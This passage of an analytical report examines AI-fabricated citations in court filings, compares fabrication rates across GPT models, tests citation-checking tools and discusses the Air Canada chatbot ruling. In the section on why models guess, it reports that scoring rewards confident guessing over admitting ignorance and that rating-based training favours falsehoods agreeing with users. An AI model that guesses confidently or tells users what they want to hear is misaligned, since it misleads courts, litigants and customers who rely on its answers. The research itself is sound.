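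Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin adds missing decisions. Demir (2026) reported in *Commit or Abstain?* that the database had 2,203 entries in October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year. The other 939 were from 2025 or earlier, but the database had only 712 entries when 2025 ended, so Charlotin added about a quarter of these older decisions later. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by 23% to match the first quarter's. That is less than the 32% by which the older count grew, though the first quarter's count may still grow a little too.

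The apparent drop in the fourth quarter is harder to dismiss. At the pace of its first eight weeks, the quarter would end with about 200 cases, less than half the number in the first quarter. But Charlotin has had the least time to find these decisions. Courts also rule after the filings they discuss (almost four months later in *Mata*), so a real fall in autumn rulings would partly reflect spring and summer filings.

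The earlier rise, by contrast, partly reflects better reporting and detection. Charlotin began collecting cases two years after *Mata* and had to reconstruct 2023 and 2024. Press coverage then brought him attention and referrals, while lawyers and judges learned to look for invented cases. Checking also became cheaper. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service, launched in 2024, that compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million. The database grew 18-fold between May 2025 and November 2026, but the number of fabrications did not necessarily grow as much.

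### Why nobody knows the rate

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, tries to estimate the rate of hallucinations in American cases. It compares the about 955 American cases in the database at the time with the roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases.

That figure understates the risk of using AI for two reasons. It leaves out every hallucination that nobody caught, as Clio acknowledges, and it includes millions of cases in which nobody used AI. Let *a* be the share of all cases in which someone drafted with AI, and *c* the share of cases with hallucinations that the database records. The rate among AI-assisted cases is then the recorded rate divided by *a* × *c*. If, for illustration, *a* were one in five and *c* one in ten, one in 41,000 would become one in 820. A change in the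 number of entries could come from a change in either share, or in how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations.

No one has a good estimate of *c*. Several groups have tried to estimate *a*, with mixed results. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, a study from MIT and the University of Southern California found AI-generated text in one in five complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It also found that federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer had nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular. But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study relied on a commercial AI detector, and that the benchmark cited in support did not include legal text.

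*The New Pro Se* (2026) used a different method, flagging complaints for features such as unusually even sentence length and words that AI models favor. It found a net increase of 9.8% in flagged complaints after AI tools arrived, but describes its measure as a proxy that does not detect actual AI use.

The most careful estimate comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where the use of AI is nearly certain. Among the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, it estimated that the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The team also showed that such estimates depend heavily on the detector's settings, which could change the share of the same complaints that a single detector flagged from 10% to 98%.

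Complaints are an imperfect guide because they mostly set out facts and claims, while lawyers cite most precedents in briefs. Still, all these studies find that AI drafting has increased. If it kept increasing through 2026 while the number of new cases really fell, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing fell faster than Charlotin's figures suggest.

### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Self-represented litigants account for most of the entries, but they would account for nearly all of them if lack of expertise were the main cause. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders that was later updated, includes an April 2026 breakdown of 1,345 incidents: 803 involve self-represented litigants, 509 involve lawyers and 16 involve judges. The remaining 17 involve everyone else, including expert witnesses.

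Vaquill AI's October 2026 count has almost the same proportions. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it publishes guides to avoiding these errors, but its figures are consistent with other sources. For instance, it dates 225 of the lawyers' cases to the end of 2025 or earlier, and the Fifth Circuit had found 239 in the same database by mid-February. Worldwide, more than 800 entries involved lawyers by November 2026, according to Hicks.

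Nobody knows how many people in each group use AI, so the split of about 60 to 40 doesn't show that people without lawyers make this mistake more often, though they do have fewer ways to avoid it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and are often unaware that AI can invent cases. Lawyers have neither excuse by now, yet they account for nearly two in five entries, and as in *Mata*, a lack of legal expertise can't explain those cases.

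### Which lawyers get caught?

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, examines the American cases involving lawyers or paralegals in a copy of Charlotin's database downloaded on October 9, 2025. Pfefferkorn removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented litigants, which left 114 cases from June 2023 to October 2025. The sample excludes filings by expert witnesses, so it omits some prominent cases, such as *Concord v. Anthropic*.

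Pfefferkorn read the court orders to identify the lawyers and the side they represented, then looked up the size of their firms. Some cases involved several firms, so the total was 129, including two government bodies.

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo practice | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

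Nine in ten of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's analysis were solo or small practices. A small practice may lack a good research service, as the firm in *Mata* did, or a colleague to check a brief. But Pfefferkorn notes that solo and small practices dominate the profession, so they would make up a large part of any list of lawyers' mistakes, and Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of these cases with their share of the profession. The analysis also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

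The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15, such as bankruptcy and family cases, didn't fit either label. The difference between plaintiffs and defendants is more informative than the difference by firm size, because an ordinary lawsuit has at least one party on each side, but it could still reflect the kinds of firms that plaintiffs hire. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticized one of them in four cases within 30 days.

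The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and LexisNexis's tools in three each. A year later, Vaquill AI found that the tool was named in only 117 of 587 cases involving American lawyers. About half of those 117 again involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers.

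ChatGPT may lead simply because it is popular. The name also covers every model OpenAI has used in the product since 2022, so the database cannot show how many of these errors came from GPT-4.

### Real cases that don't support the point

A brief can contain false law without inventing a single case. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five types:

- The cited case does not exist.
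- The citation leads to a different case from the one named.
- The case is right, but the page number is wrong.
- The quoted words do not appear in the case.
- The case does not support the point.

The last type is misrepresented authority. In one example, a defense lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for what a person suing for defamation must establish about the exact words used, but the decision doesn't discuss that question.

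According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a database lookup can catch the first two types, while the other three require the text of the opinion. Even with that text, checking is hard to automate. When Liu and colleagues tested a system they had built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on legal excerpts with planted errors, it caught only 53% of the wrong page numbers.

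Of the 2,203 matters Demir reported, 933 (42%) involved misrepresented authority. Many judges and commentators believe such misrepresentation is replacing outright invention. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit as saying that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. This shift is plausible because a tool that looks up citations will remove invented cases from a draft but leave in real cases that are wrongly described.

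The figure of 933 is a running total, so it does not by itself prove a shift. Misrepresentation was also present from the start, as Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records seven instances alongside ten fabricated citations. However, courts probably miss far more misrepresented cases than invented ones.

Misrepresented cases are also harder to blame on AI, because lawyers misdescribed precedents long before language models existed. Liu and colleagues' system found several citation errors in briefs from that period. Invented cases were rare, though the researchers found one in a court order from 2009.

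These less conspicuous errors are a better test of OpenAI's warnings. The company described errors hidden among accurate details, and a slightly wrong summary of a real, correctly cited decision fits that description much better than the incoherent *Varghese* opinion does.

### What courts punish

Most cases in the database had mild outcomes. Of the 587 cases Vaquill AI attributed to American lawyers, the database marks 116 as leading to a professional sanction and lists a dollar amount for 158, with a median of $3,000. Even if no case had both, more than half would have neither. Many ended with a warning or an order to explain. The heavier penalties often followed attempts to hide the error, as in *Mata*.

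In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ordered a Dallas lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. She had filed a brief containing invented citations in her firm's appeal against sanctions for a poorly researched complaint. According to Legal Newsline, she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to improve her prose and that the false citations came from publicly available sources. The court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

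A partial correction can make things worse. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they had cited those cases to support. Vaquill AI reports that the court called this a coverup. The financial consequences totaled $110,204.38, the largest sum the company found for an American case involving a lawyer.

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerned two California immigration lawyers who had represented three asylum seekers. Their briefs cited nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and grossly misrepresented real decisions. The lawyers blamed typographical errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. One eventually conceded that a law student who drafted the briefs might have used it.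 No licensed lawyer had read the cited cases, according to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*.

The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months. Their clients had won anyway, because the court had granted the petition the previous November. The lawyers were working in their own field, so unfamiliarity with the subject is a poor explanation for what they missed. There is also little sign that they had gradually come to trust an AI tool, since they may not have known that anyone was using one. Like LoDuca in *Mata*, they signed work they had not checked. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California fined another lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes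 this as a rare basis for a sanction.

Lawyers may cite fabricated cases again even after being caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

### Specialist tools and search engines

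In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, Casetext's assistant for lawyers, which Westlaw now offers. Vaquill AI quotes the court as saying that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A lawyer has a better reason to trust CoCounsel as if it were a legal database than Schwartz had to trust ChatGPT that way, because CoCounsel comes from a company that runs a legal database.

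Some people who file fabricated citations did not set out to use AI. In 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. Advice to be careful with chatbots would do little to help someone who thought they were using a search engine. Most of the other British cases that year involved people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals. A separate British list, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

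### When the other side and the judge miss it

The opposing lawyers exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, but that safeguard works only if the opponent checks. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The law firm Steptoe reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the district for two years.

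Judges can miss fabrications too. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a lower court's order that appeared to rest on invented cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the lower court's order as apparently the first known ruling in favor of someone who seemed to have relied on fake AI-generated citations. According to the Daily Journal, a California appeals court reversed an order in a criminal case, *People v. Alvarez*, for a similar reason that year. The higher courts corrected these errors only because someone appealed. If nobody appeals or checks the citations, an order like this stays in force and never reaches Charlotin's database.

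When a court catches an invented case, it has to name the case to explain what went wrong, and its decision then goes into the databases that other lawyers search. LexisNexis has attached warnings to such decisions since about June 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the company is now introducing a notice at the top of the page saying that the decision refers to citations that may be invalid.

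## Have better models made the problem smaller?

Newer models invent far fewer court decisions than the one Steven Schwartz used in February 2023. But OpenAI could still be right that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who see fewer errors may also check less. Total harm depends on which has fallen further, the rate of invention or the amount of checking.

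### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination as an ordinary statistical error that the usual way of grading models then rewards. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

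In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has never met a person's birthday can still learn that the answer should look like a date, and a date is what it produces. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model generates errors at roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid, or more. For facts without a pattern, this leads to a simple minimum. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. (Statisticians use the share of items seen only once to estimate how much a sample has missed.)

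Nobody can work out a case's volume and page number from the names of the parties, any more than they can work out a person's birthday from their name. Lawyers constantly repeat the citations of landmark decisions, but most decisions rarely appear in any body of text.

This explains why a model lacks the answer, but not why it fails to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it will on average score 25 points and make 75 false statements, whereas it would score zero by always answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

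The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The model that guesses on all 100 questions would score 25 − 75 × 9, or −650, so it should decline to answer. A model with 95% confidence in an answer would still gain by giving it, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or half a point.

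The argument about scoring is convincing but incomplete, and it suits a developer because it places much of the responsibility on the industry's tests. OpenAI can penalize wrong answers in its own training regardless of what public rankings reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. First, human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings favors falsehoods that agree with the user. This fits Schwartz's prompts, which asked for support for one side. Second, a mathematical proof shows that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof sets no minimum rate for ordinary questions, so a model could still almost never invent a legal case.

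### Fabrication rates from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether newer models invent fewer legal citations. They collected real court filings that contained fake citations generated by AI, inferred prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models. One prompt was a request for a formal objection, supported by relevant cases, on behalf of a woman who says she can't afford the court's fees.

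The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. They did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so their figures understate the number of bad citations in the drafts.

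About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is too large to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues rightly conclude that fabrication no longer falls consistently from one generation to the next, but GPT-5.1 still fabricated citations only about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5.

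The cause of the rise is unclear. Newer models put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had since been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. Obscure cases are harder to recall and slower to check. But the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, and one of them fabricated the least, so obscurity alone can't explain GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate.

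The models were probably citing cases from memory. The study's description of the experiment does not mention web search, and Liu and colleagues list the models by the names programmers use to call a fixed version directly, which normally involves no search unless the programmer adds it. Web search could change these results a great deal, because a model that searches can look a case up instead of recalling it.

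All eight were default models for free ChatGPT users, so Princeton CITP limits the finding to free and low-cost services. The experiment did not test the GPT-6 generation, the stronger models available to paying customers, or any model from Anthropic or Google. It also did not test GPT-4, the subject of the 2023 warnings.

*ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), an earlier study of academic references, partly fills that last gap. It examined 500 references from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all presented as real. GPT-3.5 had invented 36% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 5.4%. GPT-4 also flagged 84% of its fictional references as fictional, compared with 12% for GPT-3.5. Academic references differ from court citations, but the results suggest that GPT-4 was already a large improvement on the model behind the fake cases in *Mata*.

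### How much lost checking would cancel the gain?

Suppose a brief contains *n* citations, of which the model fabricated a share *f* and nobody looks up a share *u*. If looking up a fake citation always exposes it, and fake citations are as likely to be looked up as real ones, the expected number of undetected fakes is *n* × *f* × *u*.

The table applies this to a brief with ten citations, close to the Princeton experiment's average of about 11, assuming each model wrote one document per prompt. The fabrication rates come from the experiment, but the checking rates are invented for illustration.

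| Model | Citations fabricated | Citations left unchecked | Undetected fakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 5% | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 100% | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 19% | 0.125 |

A careful user of GPT-3.5 would let through about one fake in every eight briefs, and so would a user of GPT-4o who checks nothing. OpenAI's stronger claim, that more truthful models can do more harm overall, is therefore at least possible.

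GPT-4o's fabrication rate was about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's. For growing trust to cancel that improvement, people would have to leave about 20 times as many of their citations unchecked, which is possible only if they used to check at least 95% of them. GPT-4o would have been safer for someone who checked as little as Schwartz did.

GPT-5.1 fabricated citations at about a quarter of GPT-3.5's rate, but less careful checking could cancel out that improvement. Someone who used to leave 5% of citations unchecked would lose the whole benefit by leaving 19% unchecked. Longer lists of authorities also reduce the benefit. If a newer model puts 20 citations in a brief where an older one put ten, the number of fakes doubles at the same fabrication rate.

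OpenAI's weaker claim, that users are more likely to miss each remaining error, depends only on *u*. The Princeton experiment measured models, not their users, so it can't show whether *u* has risen.

### Can software do the checking?

If AI tools checked the citations, the unchecked share could fall without anyone becoming more careful. Liu and colleagues built a test for such tools, using 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They planted errors in half the excerpts and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case decided. The tools had to pick out the false parts and could search CourtListener and the web.

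The two best systems were GPT-5, running in software the researchers set up, and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own Claude Code product. The table gives the share of planted errors each caught.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Citation leads to a different case | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Case does not support the point | 83% | 66% |
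| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5 caught 84% of all errors with search tools and 58% without them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude caught fewer errors, 63%, but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. A lawyer might reasonably prefer Claude's results, since people tend to stop reading warnings that are usually mistaken.

Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, flagged 66% of these as fake, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and about 11% for Claude. Much of the trouble with page numbers also arose because free copies of opinions often lack the official page breaks.

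The perfect score on nonexistent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the fake citations from the names of law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, and random volume and page numbers. An invented case placed in a real volume would be harder to spot. However, the citation for *Varghese*, the best-known fake in *Mata*, led to a different case, and GPT-5 also caught every planted error of that type.

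These results suggest that a cheap automatic check could stop most filings like Schwartz's. The short excerpts had a median of two citations each, but GPT-5 ran out of its allowed 30 steps on almost 30% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole brief would take far more work.

### Research products built on legal databases

Companies that sell legal research to lawyers took a different approach, called retrieval-augmented generation. Their software fetches documents from a legal database, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its research tool.

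In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that kind of claim. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and put the questions to three commercial products and GPT-4. They then read the answers and the cited sources. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

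The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered about 42% accurately and had the highest hallucination rate. Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, answered only 19% accurately, mostly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. It draws on articles by the company's own lawyers, so it has less material to answer from.

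These percentages aren't comparable with Princeton's. Magesh and colleagues counted any answer with at least one false claim, while Liu and colleagues counted individual citations that led nowhere. Longer answers also have more chances to include a false claim, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues also designed their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the rate in a lawyer's ordinary work may be lower.

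In these examples, legal research tools cited real cases but misrepresented the law. Westlaw's product stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. It also described several decisions as holding the opposite of what the courts had decided. Lexis+ AI explained a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State* without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down.

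Finding the right documents is difficult in law because a passage with wording similar to the query may not state the law that applies. An opinion may repeat a losing argument at length before rejecting it, and a passage may state a rule from another state or one that a later court overturned. The model then has to distinguish the applicable law from the other text it retrieves.

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of an error that a citation check would miss. Someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A "yes" could cite a real rule, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases but allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who read that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they still had time to file.

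### Choosing a precedent when none fits

A model that can only cite real cases may still cite the wrong one if it never reports that it found nothing suitable. Demir tested this in October 2026 with 5,314 excerpts from court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, but the statement of what that case decided, its holding, has been removed. The model must choose the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the items by replacing the original holding with one from another case.

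The six language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The table compares three of them.

| Model | Correct on the original task | Chose a holding when none was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 38% |

Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, answered more of the original questions correctly but was only slightly better at recognizing when no answer fit. Gemini improved greatly on both measures, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it should.

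Demir's results fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess, but they don't show how the best models behave. Demir tested six small or inexpensive models at the lowest reasoning setting available. A multiple-choice question also encourages a model to answer more than an empty search result does.

Demir also tried "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items where none was right. But it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the other items, while none of the six language models did so in more than 8%. Combining two models gave the most practical result. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. But the share of items sent for human review even though the right holding was on the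 list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is a good trade for a lawyer, since an extra lookup takes a few minutes and a wrong citation may lead to a fine.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's later system cards give hallucination rates, while the GPT-4 card gave only differences between models. In the April 2025 card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on a set of questions about public figures and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones. Four months later, the GPT-5 card reported that the model's reasoning version had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's on typical ChatGPT requests, with web search available.

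Both results can be true of the same technology, because questions about little-known facts are close to the worst case for a model that can't look them up, and everyday requests answered with search are much easier. A lawyer therefore can't learn much from a single hallucination rate without knowing what type of question the model was asked and what tools it had.

Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro lists hallucination as a known limitation. Like the GPT-4 card, this card and the two OpenAI cards do not measure overreliance by testing how often people accept a model's false answers.

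### Is the problem largely fixed?

There is a strong case that search and newer models have largely solved the problem of invented court decisions. The fabrication rate had already fallen by about 95% between GPT-3.5 and the best version of GPT-4o, probably without help from search. A model that can search a legal database can confirm in seconds that a case exists, and the Princeton checkers show that models do this well. Even ordinary chatbots can have a very low fabrication rate on topics with a large, settled literature. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the questions concerned well-established science.

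The less favorable studies also tested older or weaker tools than lawyers can use in late 2026. Magesh and colleagues first published their results in May 2024, as *Hallucination-Free?*, so their product tests are at least two and a half years old. A later student thesis, *Fact or Fiction?*, found that Westlaw's research tool had improved since earlier tests, though it still hallucinated. The newest models in the Princeton experiment were free ones from 2025, and Demir used small models with little reasoning. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) warns that the tools have usually changed by the time anyone reads a study of them, and recommends looking for persistent patterns instead of exact percentages. Charlotin's recent case counts, which he thinks are falling because of better models, also suggest that the tools have improved.

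Search seems essential to this improvement. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test of recall without search, the strongest of 20 models scored below 7 out of 100 when asked for specific citations. Recalling a specific citation is harder than drafting, where a model can choose cases it knows, but the result shows that models can reliably cite little case law from memory. Telling the models they could express uncertainty reduced confident inventions but did not eliminate them.

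But search alone does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025), from Economist Writing Every Day, tested models on economics topics in the spring of 2025 and found that they still invented references even with web access. As recently as October 2026, according to Demir, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

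Lawyers who use a current model connected to a legal database probably now encounter few wholly invented cases, and an automatic lookup should catch most of those. People who represent themselves are at greater risk, partly because they are more likely to use free models. Princeton CITP suggests that developers build citation checks into free versions or automatically switch legal questions to a stronger model.

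Citations to real cases that don't support the point are a more persistent problem for both groups. They accounted for many of the errors in the legal research products, and AI checkers miss them more often than they miss invented cases. OpenAI's claim about truthfulness is also most plausible for these errors. If better models mainly remove invented cases, the remaining errors take longer to find on average, and lawyers have seen fewer obvious failures that would prompt them to check.

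## What do the Air Canada ruling and other customer-service failures show?

Lawyers can check a chatbot's citations in an independent legal database, but customers who ask a company's chatbot about the company's rules have no independent source, because the company makes the rules. The best-known dispute over this kind of chatbot advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided on February 14, 2024.

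### The chat and the linked page

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in their immediate family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already traveled, could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

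The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website that contradicted the advice. Under the policy on that page, Air Canada did not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned applying afterwards, so talking to a person did not expose the error.

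Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 and a ticket home on November 16 for $845.38, both in Canadian dollars. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

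### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt claimed $880 without a lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence. Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which one person carelessly gives false information and another loses money by relying on it. A claimant has to prove five things:

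1. The other party owed them a duty of care.
2. It made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. The airline had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. Paragraphs 27 to 29 of the decision contain the main reasoning on the remaining issues.

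In paragraph 27, Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument, which the airline had not explained, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a chatbot is part of the website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. The separate-entity theory is Rivers's reading of a broader argument, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada.

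In paragraph 28, Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers said the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In paragraph 29, Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not.

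Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have taken a last-minute flight at full price, which established the loss. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (Rivers appears to have made two addition errors of $10 each. The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give damages of $670.88.)

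### Was the chatbot a language model?

The Air Canada chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four months before it released GPT-4. Rivers noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. After the ruling, an airline spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. Many accounts still present the case as an AI hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, discusses it under a heading about liability for AI chatbot hallucinations.

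The date alone does not rule out a language model, because some businesses already had access to them in 2022. The spokesperson's statement is better evidence, although nobody tested it before the tribunal. The reply also reads like stored text, with a working link to the right page and instructions for a refund form. An outdated or badly worded script would explain all of this.

The case therefore doesn't show that a language model hallucinated, so it can't confirm OpenAI's warning about false output. It is still useful evidence about reliance and responsibility, since a customer faces the same problem whether a model or an employee wrote the wrong answer.

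The ruling is also a limited precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with only superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the ruling, the Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024) regretted that it explains so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot and argued that it had taken reasonable care despite the wrong answer. It also did not appear to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability for errors. A company that made that argument and relied on such terms would have a stronger defense than Air Canada offered.

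### Why a customer may rely on an answer that a lawyer must check

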